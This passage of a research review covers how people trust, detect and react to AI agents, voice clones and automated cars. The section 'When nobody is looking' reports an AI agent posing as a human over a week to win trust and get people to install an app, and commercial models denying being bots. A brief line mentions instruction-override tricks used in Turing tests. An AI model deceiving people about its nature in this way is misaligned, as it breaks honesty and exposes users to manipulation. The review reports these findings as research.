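In the third experiment, which ran for 18 rounds, the labelled groups behaved as before. Selectors in the hidden groups also came to favour bots, choosing them in 50 per cent of rounds in the second half against 41 per cent for humans. This is hard to explain if selectors held a single belief about all candidates, and suggests that at least some had begun to tell candidates apart by their messages. Selectors in the hidden groups also kept their points more often as the game went on, especially those whose expectations were least accurate. Jiang and colleagues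 describe this as withdrawing from investment, but their figures imply that selectors still invested in about 91 per cent of rounds in the second half, so hiding identity reduced reliance only a little over this period.

The icons worked as well as they did partly because every bot ran on the same model. If half the bots had returned 19 points and the other half 5, the average bot would have returned 12, about as much as a human. A "bot" icon would then have been nearly useless, and selectors would have needed to know which bot they had.

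### When people see only the group's total

To connect a label with behavior, people also need to see what the labeled actor did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) ran an experiment in which people knew that one group member was an AI but could not see what it did. Three humans and a computer-controlled player each received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. Each token contributed therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, although the group as a whole gained.

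The researchers told some of the 236 participants that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The fourth player contributed everything, nothing, or the group's previous average. After each of the ten rounds, participants saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

People did not contribute less when a group member was labeled an AI, although Mutzner and colleagues had predicted they would. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a formal test ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended on how much they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. After the ten rounds, each participant played a one-off game with another group member, and the label made no detectable difference in that game either. The researchers call this pattern bounded normative equivalence, meaning that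 people followed the same norms of cooperation under either label, at least when they could see only what the group did as a whole.

The researchers assigned the labels at random and scripted the fourth player identically under both, so the experiment is good evidence that the word "AI" alone had little effect on contributions in this setting. It is much weaker evidence about how people respond to an AI's behavior. The fourth player's strategy made no significant difference to contributions, but participants could not tell whether a low total came from the AI or from two stingy humans. The main analysis also controlled for the group's previous contributions, which probably removed part of the fourth player's influence, although the raw averages overlapped too. Excluding the 44 participants who doubted that their group was as described still gave no significant label effect, but made the estimate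 less precise.

These participants never saw the AI's behaviour separately, so they could not misattribute it to a particular human or condemn all AIs because one gave nothing. In the labelled groups of Jiang and colleagues' game, by contrast, every return came from a candidate with a visible icon. The two experiments together suggest that a label helps people learn about a type only when they can also see which outcomes that type produced. The games differ in many other ways, so this remains a conjecture until someone varies the feedback within a single game, as Mutzner and colleagues propose.

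### Carry-over despite a label

An encounter with a bot can affect how someone treats the next human, even when the partner is visible and labeled. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. For the first ten rounds, each participant played against a program, which the researchers described as a bot to some and as a human to others. For the next ten, each participant played with a new, human partner.

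The first partner's behaviour affected how people treated the second. In the first of two experiments, people whose partner had copied their previous move (tit for tat) had about three times the odds of cooperating with the next person as those whose partner had chosen at random. The researchers found no sign that this effect was weaker when participants believed the first partner was a bot. Separately, having played a bot roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the next human.

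Participants believed they knew who had done what, so this is not misattribution. It need not involve any belief about human reliability either. Someone may leave a game with a selfish bot in a worse mood or in the habit of defecting. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy when they deal with a bot and that this carries over into their next encounter. If so, a person could have accurate expectations of both humans and bots and still treat humans worse after dealing with bots.

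### Judging every AI by one

A state computer system in Arkansas once cut disabled people's care hours without justification. Someone in another state who hears this may wonder about the system that handles her own benefits, even if a different company built it. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested how far people draw such inferences, using 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned of a failure by one algorithm or one person in government work, such as allocating benefits, and then judged a different algorithm or a different person. They generalized more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person, an effect the researchers named algorithmic transference.

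Earlier research had mostly examined whether people keep using the same algorithm after it makes a mistake. Longoni and colleagues point out that citizens usually can't choose whether a person or a machine handles their claim. They can still decide not to apply, so people who overgeneralise from one system's mistake could miss out on benefits that a good system would have paid.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied judgments of moral character instead of competence. In their first study, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and colleagues took the blame for poor performance. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. People who read the first version thought worse of the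 assistant and of assistants of the same type in general. The effect was no larger for chatbots than for humans.

A difference appeared only in the second study, with 684 people. The researchers now named the assistant Ezal, described it simply as an AI or a human, and asked participants about AIs and humans in general. Ezal's sabotage lowered opinions of AIs when Ezal was described as an AI, but did not lower opinions of humans when Ezal was described as human.

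This double standard is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers changed both the description of the assistant and the breadth of the group between the studies, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. "Humans in general" also includes the participant and everyone she loves, so it would be surprising if one saboteur in a story changed her view of them all. People generalised equally when the groups were similarly broad, as with chatbot assistants and human assistants. Participants in the second study also judged the AI Ezal less harshly than the human one, so they were harsher towards AIs only as a group.

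In four experiments in different contexts, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found that people generalised an AI's error more broadly than a comparable human error.

Behaviour in games for money has followed a different pattern. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people, in which Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen found that a single betrayal made people less willing to trust the next stranger. The loss of trust was about twice the gain after a good experience. When the partner was an algorithm, people's trust did not fall, even if the algorithm kept all their money. Roberts's explanation is that people do not lump AI agents together, because they don't see dealing with them as social.

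This contradicts the idea that people always generalise more from AIs. Both findings could hold if people learn different things from different failures. A benefits system that miscalculates looks faulty, and other systems may share the fault. An algorithm that keeps the money in a game may seem to follow an arbitrary script, so the player learns nothing from it about the next algorithm. The method matters too, since Manoli and colleagues asked people for opinions about a fictional assistant, while the algorithms in Roberts's games took participants' money.

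### Do AIs seem more alike than people do?

Longoni and colleagues explain transference by how people sort others into groups. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and the researchers argue that AI systems are one of these other groups. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how much various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Humans scored 5.3 out of 7 and algorithms 1.9.

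That survey establishes very little, since few people would say they belong to the same group as a benefits algorithm, but the later tests are more informative. In one study, the researchers measured how alike participants thought the members of each group were and found that this helped to explain the difference in generalisation. They also measured rival explanations, including knowledge of AI, and allowed for beliefs about how often each type fails. In another study, they drew attention to the differences within each group, and they report that the result also supports their account. Changing how alike the systems seem is a stronger test than measuring it, because a measured belief may result from the generalising rather than cause it. Manoli and colleagues offer the same explanation for their second study, but only as a possibility.

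Dai and colleagues instead propose that people generalise an AI's error because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from mistakes. This belief alone explains why someone would expect the same system to err again. To expect errors from other systems, they must also assume that those systems have the same fault and are equally unable to correct it, so the explanation still relies partly on perceived similarity. The two explanations nonetheless suggest different remedies. Telling people that two systems come from different developers should help if similarity is the cause, while evidence that a system learns from its errors should help if inflexibility is.

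People could also generalise more from AIs because they know less about them. Suppose a woman has dealt with 1,000 officials, 100 of whom made a serious mistake, and ten AI systems, one of which did, so that both have failed 10 per cent of the time. One more failure by an official raises the rate to 10.1 per cent, but one more failure by an AI raises it to about 18 per cent. She would react far more strongly to the AI's failure without believing that AIs are more alike than officials. Controlling for how often people think each type fails does not rule out this explanation, because the two rates start out equal and only the amount of experience differs. If this explanation is right, transference should weaken as people meet more AI systems, and studies from the early 2020s may overstate how strong it is today.

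### When one failure is evidence about the next system

Expecting less of one AI because another has failed is an error only if the failure is weak evidence about the second system. Longoni and colleagues argue that this was generally so in their setting, because US agencies either build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. In Phoenix, by contrast, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, one after the other, so anyone who distrusted all Waymo cars after the first collision would have been right.

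How far to generalise from one system's failure to another system depends on how likely the two are to share its cause. Suppose a customer-service agent is equally likely to be good, giving the right answer 95 per cent of the time, or bad, giving it 60 per cent of the time. Before any experience with the agent, a customer should expect the right answer 77.5 per cent of the time. If the agent then gives her a wrong answer, the probability that it is bad rises from 50 to 89 per cent, and she should expect the right answer only about 64 per cent of the time.

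Her expectation of another company's agent should now depend on how likely it is to run on the same model as the first. If the two are certain to be equally good or bad because they share a model, she should expect 64 per cent from the second as well. If they are unrelated, she should still expect 77.5 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they share a model, she should expect about 73 per cent. People who condemn every AI agent after one bad answer act as though all agents share a model, and those who disregard that answer when they meet a new agent act as though none do.

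Systems built on different models can also behave alike. Jiang and colleagues gave five other language models the same instructions as GPT-4o. All of them wrote longer messages than humans, and all but one small Mistral model returned more points. A selector who had learned that one bot was generous would have been right to expect the same from most of the others. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to generalise some failures too.

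But these bots had almost no instructions beyond the rules of the game. A company can tell the same model to be generous with refunds or to refuse them, and can connect it to an accurate customer database or an outdated one. If an airline's agent quotes an old baggage fee, the airline's records are probably at fault, and another airline's agent may be accurate even if it runs on the same model. If the agent misunderstands a question with two conditions, the model is more plausibly at fault, and the customer might reasonably rephrase that question for every agent she deals with.

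## How people guess whether a counterpart is an AI

A customer who sees no label has to work out from an agent's words and behaviour whether it is a person or a machine. She notices something, such as an odd pause or a flawless sentence, and compares it with her idea of how machines behave. The comparison makes her more or less suspicious, and she adjusts how much she relies on the agent. Any of these steps can fail. There may be nothing to notice, or her idea of machines may be out of date. She may never become suspicious, or she may respond to a correct suspicion in a way that leaves her worse off.

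### Wrong ideas about machines

A few months before ChatGPT's release, *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reported six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people looking for dates. Real users had written half of them, and versions of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written the rest. In the main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Paying them for accuracy did not help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

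For 23 per cent of profiles, at least four out of five readers agreed that the writer was human, compared with the 16 per cent expected if they had guessed at random. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 62 to 66 per cent if this agreement had come from valid cues, but many of the ideas readers shared about AI writing were wrong.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI | Odds that it was AI |
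|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Nonsense | 11% higher | 23% higher |
| Grammatical errors | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Contractions | 5% lower | 13% higher |
| Words about family | 9% lower | No clear difference |

Readers would have been right 59 per cent of the time if they had relied only on repetition and nonsense as signs of AI. Because readers tend to make the same mistakes, they are also easy to fool. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then kept only the AI profiles that scored well. Readers took these for human 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for profiles written by people.

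Those language models are long obsolete, but people still misjudge what machines can do. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 Finnish speakers put written questions to another person and to ChatGPT 5.2, then decide which was which. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish, which differs markedly from the formal written language. They always took it as a sign of a human, and were right in only two of those rounds. ChatGPT wrote colloquially because its instructions were to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. It had drafted those instructions itself when the researchers asked how a language model could pass as a person.

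In earlier versions of this game, people posed as members of a group they did not belong to, and their language was the most reliable giveaway. With ChatGPT, judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about personal life or known weaknesses of language models worked somewhat better, but judges who asked about personal life were less confident in their final verdicts.

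High confidence can even go with lower accuracy. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback were right 55.4 per cent of the time overall, but less than 50 per cent of the time when they were most confident. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when they found the human text easier to read, so they seem to have assumed that people write more readably than machines.

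Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1 per cent of the time, and their confidence was justified when it was highest. It is unclear why feedback worked here and not in the 2022 experiments. Seeing the two texts side by side may have made the differences easier to learn. Participants learned to recognise GPT-4o, which may not help them with a different model.

### Conversation

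People often fail to identify an AI even when they can question it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the format Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, both trying to seem human, and then chose which was the person. After five minutes, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human in 73 per cent of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. In a later round with 15-minute games, they chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent and LLaMa again in 56 per cent. Judges could usually identify ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which they chose over the human in only 17 per cent of the 15-minute games against it.

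The successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 was told only to seem human, judges took it for a human 36 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. A customer-service AI without instructions to pass as a person would probably be easier to spot than these figures suggest.

Language models have passed some Turing tests, but in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which followed Turing's original guidelines more strictly, only one participant mistook the model for the human. The choice of model, its instructions and the time allowed could all help explain the difference.

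Most of the questions judges asked were poor tests. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk, and half touched on opinions, feelings or experiences. Asking about the weather or human experience was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because language models have learned from so much writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Such tricks would also be awkward in ordinary life, where the counterpart may well be a person who takes offence.

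People who see only a counterpart's decisions, without any conversation, may have almost no evidence of whether the counterpart is an AI, unless one type behaves in a way the other never would. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 people saw pairs of decisions from economic games, one made by a person and the other by a language model. In most games they did no better than chance at telling which was which. In the prisoner's dilemma they were right 56 per cent of the time, because the model always cooperated and people sometimes did not. When the raters could also read a reason for each decision, they beat chance in all but one game.

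### Voices

Results for voices vary more. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people recognised an AI-generated voice as AI about 60 per cent of the time, and judged a clone and the original to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies report accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent, but one found only 16 per cent for recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that brief training in what to listen for helps only modestly.

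Voice clones do not yet have the advantage that GPT-4.5 had in text. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones could sound as real as human recordings but not more real. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from both, so listeners lacked cues they might have on an ordinary call.

Machines can read a sentence aloud more easily than they can hold a conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, and 397 listeners judged the recordings. Listeners took the systems for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words and they rarely said "um". Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per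 cent for the least familiar. But familiarity made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's text games. One plausible reason is that experience helps only while machines show signs that people can learn to recognise.

Listeners in that experiment made their last judgements in September 2025, so the results are already old for voice technology. They also knew to listen for machines, whereas the Brisbane radio host had no such warning.

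### People taken for machines

Most detection studies aim to measure how often machines pass as people, but many also show how often real people are mistaken for machines. Jones and Bergen's judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, and each time they took the real person for the machine. That figure does not apply directly to daily life, because the judges had to call one of the two a machine, while someone on the telephone has no such requirement. Li and colleagues had listeners judge each recording separately, which is closer to an ordinary call. Listeners took real people for machines 13 per cent of the time in English and 30 per cent in Chinese. These rates may still be too high, because the researchers had discarded many conversations in which speakers interrupted each other, which is a sign of human speech.

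A much smaller study found more of these errors. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half read by people and half by AI voices. Most listeners labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI, and six of the eight AI recordings as human. Overall accuracy was 37.5 per cent. A figure so far below chance is hard to interpret, especially as the researchers' own analysis found that listeners had roughly no ability to tell the voices apart, rather than a tendency to get them backwards. Only two people made all the human recordings, and they may have sounded artificial because they read from scripts with the hesitations written in.

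A person mistaken for an AI can do little about it. If customers believe that machines speak politely and without mistakes, they will be more suspicious of a call-centre worker who does her job well. Conversely, some of Jones and Bergen's judges took ELIZA for human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

### When nobody is looking

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested what happens when people have no reason to suspect they are talking to an AI. They told 22 people that they would spend a week getting to know two partners over WhatsApp. One was a person with six hours' training in romance scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that added typos, delayed its answers and split long replies into several messages. Each tried to win the participant's trust and, on the seventh day, asked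 them to install a harmless app.

Participants gave the AI higher overall trust scores than the human partner (p = 0.007). The AI persuaded 46 per cent of them to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner, a difference of about six people. Participants also sent the AI most of their messages.

Several people had brief doubts during the week. One participant asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name, "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough of an excuse. In a separate check, the researchers gave three commercial models the same kind of instructions and asked them direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" None of the models disclosed that it was an AI.

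After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked out which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which made oddities that participants had explained away seem like obvious signs. The cues had probably been there all week, but participants had no reason to consider them together until the announcement. The announcement also made the task much easier, because participants now knew that there was exactly one AI and only had to decide which of two familiar partners was more like a machine.

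The study is too small to establish that AI makes a better scammer. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and most participants came from a university community. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the difference in compliance may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The study provides stronger evidence that an AI can pass as human for a week with people who aren't looking for an AI.

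### The replicant effect

Once people start looking for signs of AI, they may penalise the wrong counterparts. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. In the first, 389 participants rated ten hosts from 0 to 100 on whether they would keep a clean home, care about a guest's needs and deal honestly. Half the participants believed the hosts had written their own profiles. The others watched a short video of an AI system that had supposedly written the profiles. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

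In the second experiment, the researchers told almost 200 new participants that AI had written some of the profiles, without saying which or how many. The more strongly participants suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. Among hosts whom earlier raters had found trustworthy, each step toward AI on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated" was associated with a trust rating about 2.5 points lower. But participants may instead have decided that AI had written a profile because they disliked the host.

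In the third experiment, the researchers addressed that problem by first having other people sort profiles by how machine-like they seemed, then randomly assigning 208 participants to different beliefs about where the profiles came from.

| What participants believed or did | Trust in AI-like profiles | Trust in human-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Believed hosts wrote every profile | 71.1 | 69.3 |
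| Believed the set was mixed, saw no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Believed the set was mixed, saw (false) labels | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Believed the set was mixed, judged each profile's source | 66.2 | 69.4 |

AI-like profiles lost their small advantage whenever participants believed that the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles, and they lost most when participants had to judge the source of each one. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Hosts had written every profile, so the penalty fell entirely on people whose style happened to resemble a machine's.

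The penalty was at most about five points out of 100, and the researchers measured opinions rather than bookings. They asked about human hosts who had used AI to write for them. Some participants considered this lazy, which is a different reason for distrust than believing the counterpart is an AI. In 2019, participants didn't consider that some profiles might be AI-written until they were told. Many readers now assume this without prompting, so it may be hard to recreate the condition in which nobody wonders about the source.

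### Suspicion without discrimination

A warning about AI can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling AI from humans. Suppose a woman receives 100 calls, half from people and half from AI, and cannot tell them apart. She suspects 20 of the people and 20 of the AIs, so she is right about 50 callers: the 20 AIs she suspects and the 30 people she does not. After reading about voice scams, she suspects 35 of each. She is still right about 50 callers, because she catches 15 more AIs but wrongly suspects 15 more people. If she hangs up on everyone she suspects, she now hangs up on 70 callers instead of 40.

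Becoming warier may feel like an improvement, because people remember the machines they caught and rarely learn about the humans they wrongly turned away. In Jiang and colleagues' trust game, many players in groups without bots still suspected that bots were present.

Guessing somewhat better than chance may not help her either. In the valuer example, where half the callers were AI, guesses had to be 75 per cent accurate to be worth acting on. Most of the accuracy figures for text and voice are lower than that.

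Relying less on everyone can still be the right response to a warning. If AI callers are less reliable than people and their share has risen, any unidentified caller deserves less trust than before. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones saying people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. That is good general advice, but it doesn't help people decide whether a particular stranger is human.

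A correct suspicion helps only people who know how to act on it. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a player who spotted the generous bots and avoided them would have earned less. People may also fail to act on suspicions that should have stopped them. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with scam calls despite voicing doubts about the caller.

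## Driving among human and automated cars

On the road, people rarely speak to a counterpart and often have only a second or two to judge it. A driver changing lanes relies on the car behind to slow down. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb relies on an approaching car to stop, and a cyclist passing a side street relies on the car waiting there to stay put. If the car does something else, the person may have no time to recover.

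### What road users count on from each other

An automated car can yield and brake, and it has the same indicators and brake lights as any other car, but it cannot make eye contact, nod or wave. When a driver looks at a pedestrian waiting to cross, she can tell that he has seen her even before his car slows. With a driverless car, she has to wait until it visibly slows or rely on what she knows about such cars.

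A car that drives itself under human supervision could mislead a pedestrian more than a car with no one inside. The person in the driver's seat may meet her eye and smile even though the software, which controls the brakes, has not detected her.

A police officer slowing traffic or a road worker waving cars into another lane also relies on the driver, human or automated, to understand the gesture. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, note that human drivers depend heavily on experience, intuition and non-verbal communication, while automated cars use sensor data and rules and can misread what people intend.

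Movement can replace some of the missing signals. An automated car that brakes early may show others that it is giving way, but people don't always read its movements correctly. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) studied about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, using recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars. They calculated how hard the second car through would have had to brake to avoid the first. For human drivers who crossed second, the average was 0.69 metres per second squared when the first car was a Waymo and 0.53 when it had a human driver.

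Rahmani and colleagues suspect that people slowed late because they were unsure whether the automated car was yielding. People would also have slowed late if they expected it to yield, and the recordings don't show whether they were confused or trying to go first. Both figures describe gentle braking, so neither explanation implies many near misses.

Losing eye contact with drivers has not led to more injuries among pedestrians or cyclists, at least around Waymo's cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and estimated that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. For cyclists, the figures were 9 and 65. Consistent braking may more than compensate for the missing signals, although crash counts don't measure how often people hesitate or wait needlessly.

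### Shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars

When a car reliably gives way, others have a reason to take advantage of it. In a 2018 analysis of pedestrians and automated cars, Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that if a car always yields, everyone around it does best by going first.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behaviour in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recordings in which a Waymo's sensors tracked the vehicles around it. In 25,906 recordings, their software found 706 cases where a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of the Waymo, and 3,172 where one moved in just ahead of another human driver.

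| | Cutting in front of the Waymo | Cutting in front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The median gap was 1.99 m shorter in front of the Waymo, and the cars cutting in were 37 per cent faster. At 50 km/h, a car covers the shorter median gap in just over half a second. The difference persisted in cases where the car behind was going between 40 and 65 km/h, but it was modest. In a random pair of cut-ins, one of each kind, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57 per cent of the time. The very shortest gaps were more common in front of human drivers.

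The paper doesn't give the dates of Waymo's recordings, but the dataset dates from 2021, so the recordings are probably at least five years old. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) lists San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle and Phoenix among the locations. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco starts only in 2022, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Many of the recorded Waymos therefore probably had a person in the driver's seat, and few of the drivers around them can have had long experience with Waymos.

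Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may arise because the Waymo leaves more space in front of itself than human drivers do. For example, a driver whose car is 5 m long and who wants 8 m of clearance at each end needs a space of 21 m. If the Waymo leaves 25 m, she moves in and the recording shows a gap of 8 m. If a human driver leaves 15 m, she stays where she is and the recording shows nothing. She can cut in front of human drivers only when they leave an unusually large space, where she may end up with a longer gap behind her. She would therefore appear bolder towards the Waymo in the data even though she wants the same clearance from every car.

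The shorter gaps may also be less dangerous than they sound. The paper is inconsistent about which car was usually faster, but its median speed difference implies that the car cutting in was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, which would mean the gap was already widening.

Some of the measurements look wrong. The researchers define minimum distance as the smallest separation during the lane change, so its median cannot exceed the median gap at the start of the same lane changes. Yet in front of the Waymo, the median minimum distance is 12.10 m and the median starting gap is 7.58 m. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, close to the shortest the software would accept, while the example replayed in the paper took 2.5 seconds. Chung and colleagues, who used the same dataset, declined to draw conclusions about traffic from it because of its inaccuracies. The 1.99 m difference is therefore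 a reason to run a better study, but not a good estimate of how much people exploit automated cars.

Even an accurate figure would not show why drivers accept shorter gaps in front of a Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may exploit the car by deliberately taking gaps they would not take in front of a human driver. Others may have noticed, perhaps without thinking about it, that the Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably. If it does, accepting a shorter gap in front of it could be calibrated reliance.

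### What drivers believe about automated cars

Experiments can separate the effect of a driver's beliefs about another car from the effect of that car's behaviour. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024, *In the driver's mind*) had 30 people overtake a slow car in a driving simulator while another vehicle approached in the opposite lane. In one session, participants believed that the oncoming vehicle was automated. In the other, an experimenter sat beside them and pretended to drive it using a disconnected simulator. The same program controlled the vehicle in both sessions, so only its appearance and the participants' belief about it changed.

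Across 3,438 decisions, the researchers found no evidence that believing the oncoming driver was human affected how often people overtook. The odds of overtaking were about 13 per cent higher when people believed this, but the data are compatible with anything from 10 per cent lower to 40 per cent higher. Participants varied considerably.

Mohammad and colleagues noticed that the results of earlier experiments varied with what participants had been told. Drivers accepted shorter gaps with automated cars than with human-driven ones in studies by Soni and colleagues and by Trende and colleagues, who had both told participants beforehand how automated cars behave. Three studies that gave no such information found no difference.

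This suggests that labeling a car "automated" has little effect by itself, and that drivers take shorter gaps when they believe an automated car will give way. Drivers who have never heard that these cars are cautious have no reason to do so. If so, news stories about cautious robotaxis could change how people drive around them.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of the compared experiments gave some drivers the information and withheld it from others. The studies also differed in other ways, and Soni and colleagues had only 18 participants. People who have just heard that automated cars are cautious may also guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly.

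Overtaking is also a poor test of exploitation. The oncoming vehicle first appeared 240 or 280 m away, too far for anyone to see a face, and few people would rely on a stranger braking to avoid a head-on crash. In some trials the oncoming vehicle braked hard for two seconds and then sped up again, which might have looked like an offer to give way, but participants overtook no more often. They seem to have judged distance and speed and mostly ignored whether the other driver might give way, so their beliefs about that driver would have had little effect. In earlier research, similar brief braking did influence drivers at junctions, where a crash would usually be less severe and drivers routinely give way.

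Following a car closely is a form of reliance on it, and studies of following distance also suggest that this reliance depends on what drivers believe about the car. Rahmani and colleagues describe an experiment with Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt, in which people felt more comfortable behind the automated car and followed it more closely. Research that divided drivers into believers and sceptics found that only the believers followed automated cars more closely. Chung and colleagues summarise field experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers changed how they followed an automated car only when they could see that it was automated.

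In most recordings of ordinary traffic, people leave a shorter time gap behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. These drivers were not in an experiment, so nobody had coached them. But they chose which car to follow and how fast to go, and if an automated car drives more steadily than a human, people can follow it closely whatever they believe about it.

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that drivers in a simulator kept short gaps less often as the share of automated trucks rose. The proportion of following time spent at short gaps fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. Drivers also looked at trucks more and cars less, so the size of the vehicles may have mattered as much as the automation. Stable differences between drivers were larger than any of the experimental effects.

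Distrust doesn't reliably make people safer either. Pan and colleagues had 36 drivers in a simulator respond to an automated car joining a motorway in front of them, then fill in a questionnaire on trust. Among cautious drivers with high trust, the median closest time gap to the automated car was 2.44 seconds. Among cautious drivers with low trust, responses varied more and the gap fell as low as 0.84 seconds. The researchers attribute this to distrustful drivers reacting inconsistently. However, participants rated their trust after the encounter, so an uncomfortably close merge could have lowered their trust rather than resulted from it.

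### One car, several possible drivers

You can recognise an automated car without knowing whether a person or software is driving it. Engineers sort driving systems into levels. At Levels 0 to 2, which this report calls driver assistance, a human must supervise at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving, the system does the driving itself when engaged. The same car model can be driven in more than one of these ways. The owner of a Tesla Model Y can steer it or supervise software that steers, and Tesla has also used the model as a robotaxi. Unless an exterior lamp shows the difference, the car looks the same to a driver in the next lane.

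Roof sensors are not a reliable sign that a car is driving itself either. nuPlan, one of the large research datasets that Rahmani and colleagues considered, comes from a sensor-equipped car that a person drove. Teoh and colleagues examined 977 incidents that US companies had reported involving vehicles capable of Level 4 driving, which needs no human driver under specified conditions. A person had been driving in 107 of them. According to Carrier Management (2026), Teoh and colleagues judged 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, of which 64 happened in driverless operation and the other 25 while someone supervised.

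Fleets of automated cars also drive differently. At the stop-sign junctions, Rahmani and colleagues measured the time between one car leaving the point where two paths crossed and the next car arriving there. Human drivers who followed another human through took 4 to 5 seconds on average. Waymos that let a human go first took 5.3 seconds, and Lyft's cars took 7.4.

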